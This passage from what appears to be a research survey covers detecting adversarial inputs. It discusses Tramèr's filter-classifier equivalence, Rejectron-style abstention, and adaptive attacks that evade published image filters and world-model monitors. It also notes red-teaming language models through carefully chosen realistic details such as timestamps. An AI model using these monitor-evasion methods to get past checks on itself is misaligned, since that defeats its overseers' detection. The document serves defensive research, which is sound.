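*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) gives some support to the strong version of the claim. It describes attacks on world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see in the next few moments. A planner may use the prediction to choose an action, or a safety check may use it to block one. The attacker slightly alters the current camera image to make the prediction wrong.

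The filter in this study examines the world model's prediction, not the camera image. The world model predicts by removing noise, as a diffusion model does. The filter measures how strongly the model would still correct a finished prediction, on the assumption that a natural one needs little correction. Its AUC was 89% at the smallest of three perturbation budgets and 100% at the two larger ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 62% of attacks at the smallest budget and all of them at the larger two. Simple statistics, such as the size of the numbers in the prediction, did no better than chance.

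Chen and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack designed to increase the damage to the prediction while lowering the filter's score. They measured damage as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attacked and unattacked predictions, so 0 means no change in direction. A weight λ set how much evading the filter counted in the attack's objective.

| λ | Damage | Share of full damage | Filter's AUC |
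|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 86% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.156 | 56% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.064 | 23% | 6% |

The table shows a milder trade-off between evading the filter and doing damage than Chen and colleagues describe. They conclude that an attacker cannot evade the filter without giving up the damage, because a damaged prediction is by nature off the manifold. At λ = 2, however, the AUC was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the filter tended to rate attacked predictions as more natural than genuine ones, and the attack still kept more than half its damage. A setting between 0.5 and 2 would presumably have reduced the filter to guessing while losing between 14% and 44% of the damage.

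The attack at λ = 2 still caused average damage of 0.156, above the 0.1 threshold at which one of the study's own checks marks a prediction as unreliable. In a separate run, the full attack caused damage of 0.266, while random changes of the same size caused 0.013.

The adaptive test covered four tasks and one way of combining the two goals, which is little evidence for a general claim about adaptive attackers. It also doesn't show whether the remaining damage could make a robot fail. The clearest failure came from a different system, where a tiny change to the camera image cut the success rate to 5%, compared with 70% for random noise of the same size. That result comes from 20 trials of one task, and Chen and colleagues report no test of the filter on that system. On the system they did protect with the filter, a robot that could correct its course from real camera feedback succeeded 96.6%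 of the time under attack and 97.8% of the time without an attack. Their other results became weaker with more data. A safety gate based on the denoiser had an AUC of 100% in a pilot with a sample of three, but 77% with a sample of 179.

A prediction can also be wrong and still look natural. Chen and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a particular false future. They failed in all eight cases where that future belonged to a different scene, but when it showed the same scene with the robot following a different instruction, they fooled a checking program in all five cases. For a planner, a plausible prediction of the wrong action could be worse than an obviously garbled one.

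### Details that are realistic whatever they are

Natural inputs also contain details that could easily have been different. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, discusses this problem for language models in *Project* (2025). Roger wants to find inputs that would make a model misbehave with ordinary users, so needs a rule to exclude contrived ones. Roger rejects the two obvious rules, that an input should look realistic and that it should be likely.

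The example is a record of an AI agent's work with many timestamps precise to the millisecond. Roger would not be surprised if some carefully chosen timestamps made a model behave badly, just as carefully chosen pixel values fool an image classifier. If the record has 100 timestamps and the last three digits of each could be anything, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible versions. They all look equally realistic, so a test of how realistic a record looks can't exclude the version an attacker picked.

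A likelihood test does no better, because every version, including the genuine one, has a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰⁰. A threshold strict enough to reject the attacker's version would also reject real records. Roger adds that the problem arises even for short texts. After seeing examples from AdvBench, a collection of brief harmful requests, a language model gave another request from the same collection a likelihood of about 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. So a request can be typical of its kind and still be very unlikely to appear among a million real ones.

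Roger's alternative limits the tester's choice of inputs. A program that imitates ordinary users produces a different input for each seed, a number that fixes its random choices. If a model will receive a million inputs in use, the tester may pick only from the inputs produced by a million seeds. Finding a bad case among them suggests one would also occur in real use. Searching a million complete inputs is slow, so Roger suggests splitting the seed, for example by choosing one of 1,000 first halves and then one of 1,000 second halves. This lets the tester drop unpromising beginnings early.

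The rule works for a tester who agrees to follow it, but a filter cannot impose it on an attacker. The attacker's version differs from the genuine record in that the attacker found it by searching through many alternatives, but the filter receives only the result. An attacker has similar freedom with photographs, because the faint noise from a camera's sensor could have taken countless other values. To catch an input with realistic details chosen this way, a filter would have to detect that the main model's answer is wrong, which may be as hard as finding the right answer.

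## Is rejecting an adversarial input easier than classifying it?

Tramèr proved that, for small changes to natural inputs, a filter can withstand changes at most twice as large as a classifier can, if computing time doesn't matter. Filtering seems easier because a classifier has to identify the panda in an altered picture, while a filter only has to detect that something is wrong. Many researchers turned to filters for this reason after robust classification proved hard.

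### Turning a filter into a classifier

Suppose a filter and a classifier together have a robust accuracy with rejection of 90% against changes up to distance ε. Tramèr's theorem gives a way to turn them into a classifier that never rejects an input and has a robust accuracy of at least 90% against changes up to ε/2. The new classifier also does at least as well as the original pair on unaltered inputs.

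As before, let f be the pair, which returns either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥. The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows.

1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take a natural image x with true label y on which the pair succeeds. By definition, f(x) = y, and f returns either y or ⊥ for every image within ε of x. An attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, the label must be y. If f rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may find a different image x′ first, but the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) limits how far x′ can be from x:

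d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So f's label for x′ is also y, and the new classifier is right.

A made-up example on a line shows where the factor of two comes from. A natural panda is at 0 and a natural gibbon is at 10. The pair labels any point within 1 of either animal as that animal and rejects everything else. It withstands changes of up to 8, because the gibbon labels begin at 9. If an attacker moves the panda to 4, the pair rejects it. The new classifier searches 4 in each direction, from 0 to 8, finds only points labelled "panda", and answers correctly. If the attacker moves the panda to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds both labels, so the answer may be wrong. The pair can easily reject the point at 5, but the point's position doesn't show which animal it started as.

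Tramèr compares rejecting and classifying adversarial inputs to detecting and correcting errors in a code. For example, a sender might transmit each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error, but can correct only a single flip, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

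The new classifier is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 4 steps out of 255 in either direction, the search covers about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. Gradient descent could look for an accepted picture, but it might fail to find one that exists.

### Turning a classifier into a filter

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the filter rejects any input x̂ that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x to an x̂ up to ε away. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it y. That point is also within ε/2 of x̂, so the filter rejects x̂ if x̂ has any other label. This argument needs a halfway point, which exists for the L2 and L∞ distances but not for every distance. For instance, if distance means the number of words changed, two sentences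 that differ by one word have no halfway point between them.

The filter has a high false alarm rate, because it also rejects natural images that lie close to a decision boundary. The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% against L∞ changes of up to 8/255. A filter built from it would have the same robust accuracy against changes of up to 16/255. But it would reject the 20% of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

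Rejection can still be useful. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier trained without outside photographs had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. A classifier from the same 2021 project has a robust accuracy of 64.58% at 8/255 on RobustBench. By the reverse construction, a slow filter could have reached about 79% at 8/255, roughly 14 percentage points more than that classifier achieved without rejection.

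### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check claims about filters. By the theorem, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 implies 90% ordinary robust accuracy at 4/255, far above the record of 79% at the time. Without that comparison, the claim may sound plausible, since few people know what to expect from a filter.

Most papers on filters report false alarms and misses instead of robust accuracy, so Tramèr used the lower bound given earlier, which subtracts the false alarm, miss and ordinary error rates from 100%. For example, a CIFAR-10 filter by Raghuram and colleagues had 20% false alarms, 19% misses and 5% ordinary errors at an L2 distance of 4, which implies a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56%. The theorem then gives a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

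Tramèr checked 14 published filters this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows nine of the 14. Six are by Grosse, Feinman, Miller, Yin, Roth and Jha, each with colleagues. Another is Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal component filter. The other two use scores described earlier: local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) and the Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues).

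| Filter | Images | Distance ε | Implied robust accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2, as of Tramèr's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
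| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Miller and colleagues' filter, for example, implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, while the best classifier reached 30% at that distance. Only the filters of Roth and Jha and their colleagues imply nothing surprising, but the claims made for them could still be false.

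The survey is a little unfair to some designers, because it treats a miss rate measured on fixed attacks as a claim about the worst possible attack. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. The survey does establish that these miss rates almost certainly understate how often an adaptive attacker could succeed. Later attacks broke many of the filters.

Robust classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to support the most ambitious claims. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the highest scores under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best score is 87.28% at an L2 distance of 0.5 and 75.28% at an L∞ distance of 8/255. RobustBench lowers the L∞ model's score to 73.10% because of a stronger attack, so a model with 73.71% ranks first there. On ImageNet, the best model in Bunzel's list reaches 62.12% at 4/255, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*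 (2024) reports 71.0% for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

A larger budget can only make classification harder, so no known classifier exceeds these figures at larger distances. Yin and colleagues' filter implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 0.85, but the best classifier reaches only 87.28% at 0.5. Lee and colleagues' filter implies 81% at 10/255, but the best result at 8/255 is 73.71%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's filter implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, which is also above the best result at 4/255. All three implied classifiers would still be breakthroughs today. Anyone who claims more than about 74% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 is also claiming a record for classification.

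### Does a slow classifier count as a breakthrough?

The theorem only produces an impossibly slow classifier, so a designer could object that it might well be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr thinks this is possible but unlikely. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which attacks the training images at every step and teaches the network the right labels for the altered versions. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images, so the difficulty is staying robust on new images. That suggests a shortage of data rather than computing power, and the theorem's construction needs no extra data. The construction also uses unlimited computing power only when classifying an input, which is presumably less useful than having it during training.

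Later progress complicates this argument. The best 2021 entries on RobustBench reached about 66%, while the current leader, trained on 300 million synthetic images and no additional photographs, reached 73.71%. Generating those images took computing power, so extra computing can raise robustness, at least during training. But a gain of seven points in three years is small compared with the 45-point gap that Miller and colleagues' filter implied.

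The theorem also extends some known limits on classifiers to filters. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. No filter can avoid this tradeoff at 2ε, because the theorem would turn it into a classifier that avoids it at ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance for filters as ε/2, which appears to be a slip.) Proofs that robust classification requires more training data extend to filters in the same way.

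### Filters with proofs

Tests can overstate a defence's robustness because an attack may miss errors. Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof. For a filter, the proof shows that every allowed change to the input leads to either the right label or a rejection.

Tramèr compared a certified filter by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10.

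| Certified filter | Certified classifier |
|---|---|
| 37% at 8/255 | 39% at 4/255 |
| 32% at 16/255 | 33% at 8/255 |

The theorem predicts that the figures in each row will be about the same, and they differ by at most two points. This supports the theorem less than it seems to. Unlimited computing clearly helps with certification, because a slow program could certify an image by checking every possible change. It would therefore not have been very surprising if a filter had beaten the best certified classifier at half the distance. The close match does show that designers working on the two problems separately had made about equal progress.

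Certification also makes a version of the reverse construction practical. A system can try to certify each incoming image and reject any it can't certify. Certification always fails on an image within ε/2 of a different label, so the filter rejects every image it should. But certification also fails on some robust images, which adds false alarms.

### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr knows of no efficient way to turn a filter into a classifier, and doubts that searching for a nearby accepted image could be one. A fast filter might therefore exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier. Researchers have used cryptography to construct artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient program can learn it. The theorem doesn't extend those results to filters, because a filter for such a task would imply only that a slow classifier exists.

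The proof also requires a true distance between images, and some attacks don't define one. One example is the adversarial patch, a small block of pixels that an attacker can change freely, as with a sticker on a road sign. Suppose a filter can handle any single patch of up to 50 pixels, and a designer tries to turn it into a classifier for patches of 25. An attacker puts a 25-pixel patch in the top left corner. The classifier's search might then find an accepted image by changing 25 pixels in the bottom right. That image differs from the original in two opposite corners, which no single 50-pixel patch can cover, so the filter doesn't guarantee that its label is correct.

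The argument does work for a filter that can handle any two patches. Every image the search finds then differs from the original by at most two patches, one from the attacker and one from the search, so a filter for two patches implies a slow classifier for one. It is still an open question whether detecting a single patch is much easier than classifying correctly despite it. The theorem also doesn't apply to images made from scratch with a generator, because they have no natural original from which to measure distance.

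It doesn't cover tests on whole batches either. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study a defender who may flag inputs and an attacker who may submit anything, both with limited computing power. The defence works if it either answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. They prove that every learnable classification task has either such a defence or a single attack that fools every defender, provided the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing budget.

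However, the guarantee can be very weak. For one choice of parameters, it is only that the attacker's inputs get wrong answers at most 54% of the time, or that the two flag rates differ by at least 0.1 percentage points.

### Learning when to abstain

Tramèr's theorem links filtering adversarial inputs to classifying them robustly, a problem that remains largely unsolved. Goldwasser and colleagues got a positive result in a different setting. Their attacker can submit any input, with no limit on perturbation size, but their system receives the whole batch of test inputs before deciding which to reject.

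An attacker can submit inputs so unlike the training data that nothing in the data indicates their labels, so the system must be able to reject inputs. It also needs to examine them in a batch, because otherwise an attacker can look for a single error that the system accepts and submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind spammers who make many variations of explicit images to get past a detector, where each copy may look normal by itself but a thousand in the same batch look suspicious.

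Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true rule belongs to a fixed class of rules. It first picks a rule h from this class that fits the labelled training examples, then repeats two steps.

1. Among the other rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
2. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which the two rules differ. Otherwise stop.

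Suppose the true rule is that messages scoring between 40 and 60 are spam. The training set contains spam with scores from 45 to 55 and harmless messages below 30 and above 70, so the system learns a classifier, h, that labels messages as spam if they score between 45 and 55. An attacker discovers that spam scoring 42 gets through and puts 100 such messages into a batch of 1,000. A classifier that used the interval from 42 to 55 would fit the training data just as well, but it would label those 100 messages differently from h. They make up 10% of the batch, which is above the threshold ε, set here at 5%, so Rejectron rejects them.

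Rejectron makes few errors on the inputs it accepts because the true rule is always one of the candidates. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on all of them, and Rejectron would not have stopped. It rejects few natural inputs because it never rejects a training example, and natural test inputs come from the same distribution. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds.

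The exact guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have d = 2, because they can produce any labelling of two points but can't label three points "spam, harmless, spam". With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of the batch that Rejectron accepts and mislabels is at most

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

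The share of natural test inputs that it rejects is also at most ε*. Both limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker submits.

For d = 10 and δ = 1%, ε* is about 17% with 10,000 examples of each kind and about 2% with a million. Neural networks have much larger VC dimensions, and if d were a million, reducing ε* to 10% would take nearly seven billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes no algorithm can do much better, because the total of errors and false alarms must be at least some constant times √(d/n).

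The guarantee limits only the share of errors, so at 2% an attacker could still get 20,000 wrong answers out of a batch of a million. In the spam example, a single message with a score of 42 would get through. The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and false alarms below √η, up to a constant factor. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

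Rejectron rejects inputs on which plausible rules disagree, however natural they look, so it is not a realism filter. Goldwasser and colleagues considered training a model to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejecting whatever was clearly different. They found this insufficient, because a simple model may be unable to separate a dense cluster of attacks from the natural inputs around it. A second algorithm, URejectron, is closer to a separate filter. It ignores the labels and rejects an input if any two rules that agree on nearly all the training inputs disagree on it. It can screen inputs for any classifier, but it may reject more than necessary.

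### Why the two results are compatible

Tramèr's theorem seems to imply that good filters are about as rare as good robust classifiers, while Goldwasser and colleagues prove that good filters exist for every class of limited complexity. The two results are compatible because they define a good filter differently.

Tramèr's proof requires the classifier and detector to correctly label or reject every point within ε of a natural input, including points nobody has submitted. Rejectron guarantees few errors only on the inputs in the batch, so it could accept and misclassify a nearby image outside the batch. Tramèr's search could find that image and return the wrong label, so this method can't turn Rejectron into a robust classifier.

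The order of moves also differs, because Tramèr's filter is fixed before the attack begins, whereas Rejectron selects what to reject after the attacker has committed to a batch. The attacker may know the algorithm and predict its response to any batch, but the defender still moves last. Defences are usually tested with the attacker moving last, and the reverse order is realistic only for services that can wait, such as one that checks a day's uploads overnight.

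### Later extensions

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data, which can be impractically slow even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced it with a learner that only needs to tolerate noise in one of the two labels, and proved that no weaker learner is sufficient. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that stay efficient as the number of input features grows, for basic classes such as halfspaces, which divide inputs with a flat boundary. These results do not yet cover the neural networks that filters are meant to protect.

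*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) removes the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an attacker may insert any number of them among the natural ones. The system either answers or abstains, then learns the true label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but abstaining counts against it only on natural inputs.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, worked out the best possible results for several versions of this problem. When the system knows the exact distribution of natural inputs, it keeps a list of all the rules that still fit, along with a number Θ that measures how much those rules could disagree about natural inputs. For each new input, it calculates what Θ would become under either label. If both values would still be large, it abstains.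 Otherwise it gives the answer that leaves Θ larger, so that a mistake cuts Θ to at most three-quarters of its value. Θ starts below (1 + β)ᵈ, where β is a setting that the designer chooses, and never falls below 1, so

number of mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

On average, the system abstains on at most 2T/β natural inputs, where T is the total number of inputs. With d = 10 and both T and β equal to a million, it makes at most about 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two natural inputs on average.

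Without that knowledge, the best balance is about √(dT) mistakes and as many unnecessary abstentions. In the same example, this is about 3,200 of each, ignoring a constant factor and assuming that the attacker chooses all the inputs in advance. An accurate model of natural inputs would therefore be very valuable, though this system uses it to measure disagreement between rules rather than to reject improbable inputs.

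The known guarantees are much weaker against an attacker who adapts to the system's answers. For linear classifiers with p features and T inputs, the limit on mistakes includes a term proportional to p⁵ log⁵ T. With ten features and a million inputs, p⁵ log⁵ T is about 50 billion, far more than the number of inputs. The basic model also assumes that the system always receives the true label afterwards. This holds for Blanchard and colleagues' example, a processor that predicts which way a program will branch, but an image service rarely gets such feedback. Blanchard and colleagues also give versions for systems that receive the label only when they answer, but these still need feedback on every answer.

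*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo et al., 2023) combines the two lines of theory. Its system receives the test batch, as Rejectron does, but faces an attacker with a perturbation budget. It uses Tramèr's reverse construction to reject inputs close to a class boundary. In theory, the option to reject lets the system withstand changes three times as large as it could with the batch alone. The proof has a gap, however, because the method may fail to find a classifier that meets the proof's conditions.

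They also built a practical version for neural networks, partly because Goldwasser and colleagues' method had done poorly with neural networks under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy with rejection was 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they knew of. By 2024, the leading classifier on RobustBench had reached 73.71% at the same distance without using the batch or rejecting any images.

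## What happens when attackers target the image filter too

Since 2017, researchers have designed attacks against many published image filters, and nearly all of those filters failed. Some did force the attacker to make larger changes to the image, so the size of the required change matters as well as the success rate.

### Ten filters tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten filters from seven papers, including those of Grosse, Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong label t chosen in advance. It minimises

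‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( R − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ₜ is the classifier's score for t, R is the highest score among the other labels, and κ is the lead the attacker wants t to have. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. As before, c balances closeness against success, and the program tries different values.

To attack a filter as well, they ran this program on the combined classifier G described earlier, which outputs an extra class, "adversarial", whenever the filter flags an input. They kept the extra class's score on the same scale as the classifier's scores because one value of c has to work for the whole objective. If one part varied by a factor of thousands and the rest by a factor of two, no value of c would work well.

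Grosse's and Gong's filters, trained on images from this attack, caught 98.5% and 98% of fixed attacks on new MNIST digits. When the attack targeted the filters too, it succeeded every time. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 without a filter to 2.26 with Grosse's (up 10%) and 2.31 with Gong's (up 13%). On CIFAR-10, the filters did poorly even against fixed attacks, rejecting 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacks.

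Metzen's filter caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against their own fixed attack, and the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Attacks designed to evade the filter changed the images by an average of 0.227, up from 0.169 (a 34% increase), but the altered pictures still looked the same as the originals.

Li and Li's cascade failed even without an adaptive attack. Its first stage caught 62% of attacked digits but also wrongly flagged 37% of natural ones. An image must pass every stage, so the whole cascade rejected 92% of natural digits and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 pictures.

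Another defence, by Bhagoji and colleagues, gave the classifier only the patterns in each digit that vary most across the training images. With 25 patterns instead of all 784, the attacker had to make changes nearly three times as large. But the design required a simple type of network, and an unprotected convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool.

Feinman's density filter did better on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner first built an ordinary adversarial digit, then adjusted it until its density was above the median for training images. This took an average change of 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 the filter did not work even against fixed attacks, which usually raised an image's density.

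### Attacking a filter without access to it

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether secrecy would help. They split the training images in half and trained a separate model with Grosse's defence on each half. They then attacked one model with full access and submitted the resulting images to the other. The images fooled the second model 98% of the time.

These transferable attacks needed an average change of 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 needed with full access. But little of that increase is due to the filter, because transferring an attack between two unprotected classifiers already took a change of 5.1. For Metzen's filter, 84% of attacks transferred, and increasing the size of the change by a further 28% raised this to 98%. An attacker with only 5% of the training images evaded the density filter as easily as one with full access.

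MagNet was a harder test of secrecy, because Meng and Chen claimed protection only against attackers who knew the classifier but not the autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that fooled all of these copies. They minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier losses) + d · Σ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

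The classifier losses measure how far each reconstruction of the image is from getting the chosen wrong label. Dⱼ is the suspicion score from autoencoder j and τⱼ is its threshold, so the last sum is zero once every copy of the filter accepts the image. For a safety margin, the attack uses stricter thresholds that reject 1% of natural images, while MagNet's rejected only 0.1%.

The images were then tested on a MagNet with 16 different autoencoders. The attack succeeded on 99% of the first 1,000 MNIST test images and 100% of the first 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The average change to an image rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Picking an autoencoder at random gave little protection, because an image that fooled 32 autoencoders usually fooled another one too.

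They also broke APE-GAN, a purification defence that uses a generator to remove adversarial changes. The attack caused the generator to move the images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 before purification to 5.8 afterwards.

### When a failed attack misleads the tester

Feinman's second filter leaves dropout on and rejects an image if the network's answers vary too much between runs. It caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's fixed attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner then targeted the filter using the combined classifier G, it still detected 60% of the attacks. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the filter caught most adaptive attacks.

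The attack failed because of a weakness in its objective. The filter calculates its score from the network's probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner switched to a simpler objective. They took many copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and searched for an image that gave the same wrong label on all of them. If every copy agrees, the filter has no variation to detect.

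The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST it needed an average change of 3.68, compared with 2.05 without the filter. On CIFAR-10 it needed 1.1, about five times the unprotected figure. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. They attributed the increase to the randomness, since an attacker who cannot predict which units will be off is in much the same position as one who cannot access the model.

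A low success rate can therefore mean that a filter is robust or that the search was poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists some signs of a poor search:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient descent misses.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails.

The last sign of a failed search appeared in tests of the filter based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Its designers ran an adaptive attack that never succeeded, even when it could change images without limit. The search failed because the gradient accounts only for an image's current nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image.

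Athalye and colleagues got past this filter without targeting it. They attacked the bare classifier with a high κ, changing each colour value by at most 0.015, or about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the filter accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The designers had told them that LID was a way to study adversarial inputs, not a defence.

*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) reports that the filter detected attacks of varying confidence poorly, even after being trained on them. Researchers still use intrinsic dimensionality, and *GradID* (2025) applies it to gradients instead of activations.

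### Defences that hide the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels at 0.53 and 0.531 both become 0.5, so the slope is zero and gradient descent stops. But rounding changes each value only slightly, so the attacker can run the real defence to get its answer, then calculate the slopes as if the defence had returned the image unchanged. These slopes are not exact, but following them over many steps usually leads to an adversarial image. For defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the slopes over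 many random draws.

PixelDefend's purification step is vulnerable to the same method. Its designers reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier against perturbations of about 8/255, and the new attack reduced this to 9%. This confirms that the designers' own attack failed because its search missed adversarial images that existed.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest one that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own images, using changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed without the defence. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these digits unaltered, and the classifier would misclassify them. The real version only approximates the closest digit, which disrupted this attack, but a second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

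### Filters that came with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, four of which filtered images. Nearly all thirteen came with adaptive tests, but the team found stronger attacks on every one.

Roth and colleagues' filter adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores shift. They reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It catches two common types of attack for different reasons. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image just past a class boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class. An attack that maximises the loss makes the classifier abnormally confident, and noise reduces that confidence.

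Tramèr and colleagues aimed between these extremes. They picked a natural image from another class and altered the original image until the classifier's scores for the two matched. The filter detected only 17% of these attacks, and a version with ten sources of noise detected 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, detection fell to zero. The filter was one of the few whose claimed results had looked plausible in Tramèr's comparison with robust classifiers.

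Hu and colleagues used a similar idea in a filter with two tests. It rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's answer, or if an attack program needs too many steps to change it. Natural images are supposed to pass both tests because they resist noise but lie fairly close to the classifier's decision boundary. They tested the filter with an attack that combined four goals in one objective, which Tramèr and colleagues thought was too complicated to optimise.

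In the much simpler replacement attack, Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then blended it with the original. If a blend was too far from the decision boundary, they moved it closer to the original, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved it back toward the adversarial image. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the filter detected none of the adversarial images.

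Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's filter rejects images that get unusual class probabilities from a generative classifier. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues evaded it every time by altering each image to match the internal activations produced by a natural image from another class. The MNIST version's answers were so random that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered digits on any given run, so an attacker could submit the same unaltered digit repeatedly until the system made a mistake.

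The filter by Yin and colleagues partly withstood attack. It has one detector per class, and each detector learns to reject attacked images from the other classes. If the classifier labels an image "gibbon", the gibbon detector must also accept it. In their adaptive test, Yin and colleagues tried to raise the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest, even if the classifier had given the image a different label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and attacked only its detector.

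When the attack targeted the filter too, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a 5% false alarm rate. In a second version of the defence, where the detectors also do the classifying, it fell from 55% to 37%. Running the attack for longer and from more starting points lowered these figures by only about one percentage point, so they are probably close to the true values. Even 37% is lower than a classifier can achieve through ordinary adversarial training.

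### When fooling one model alerts the other

Most attacks on a classifier and filter together minimise the classifier's loss plus the filter's suspicion score multiplied by a weight, λ. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. The search may keep lowering the suspicion score long after the filter would accept the image, while the classifier still gives the right label. This wastes part of the perturbation budget. The best λ is also unknown in advance and may change during the search.

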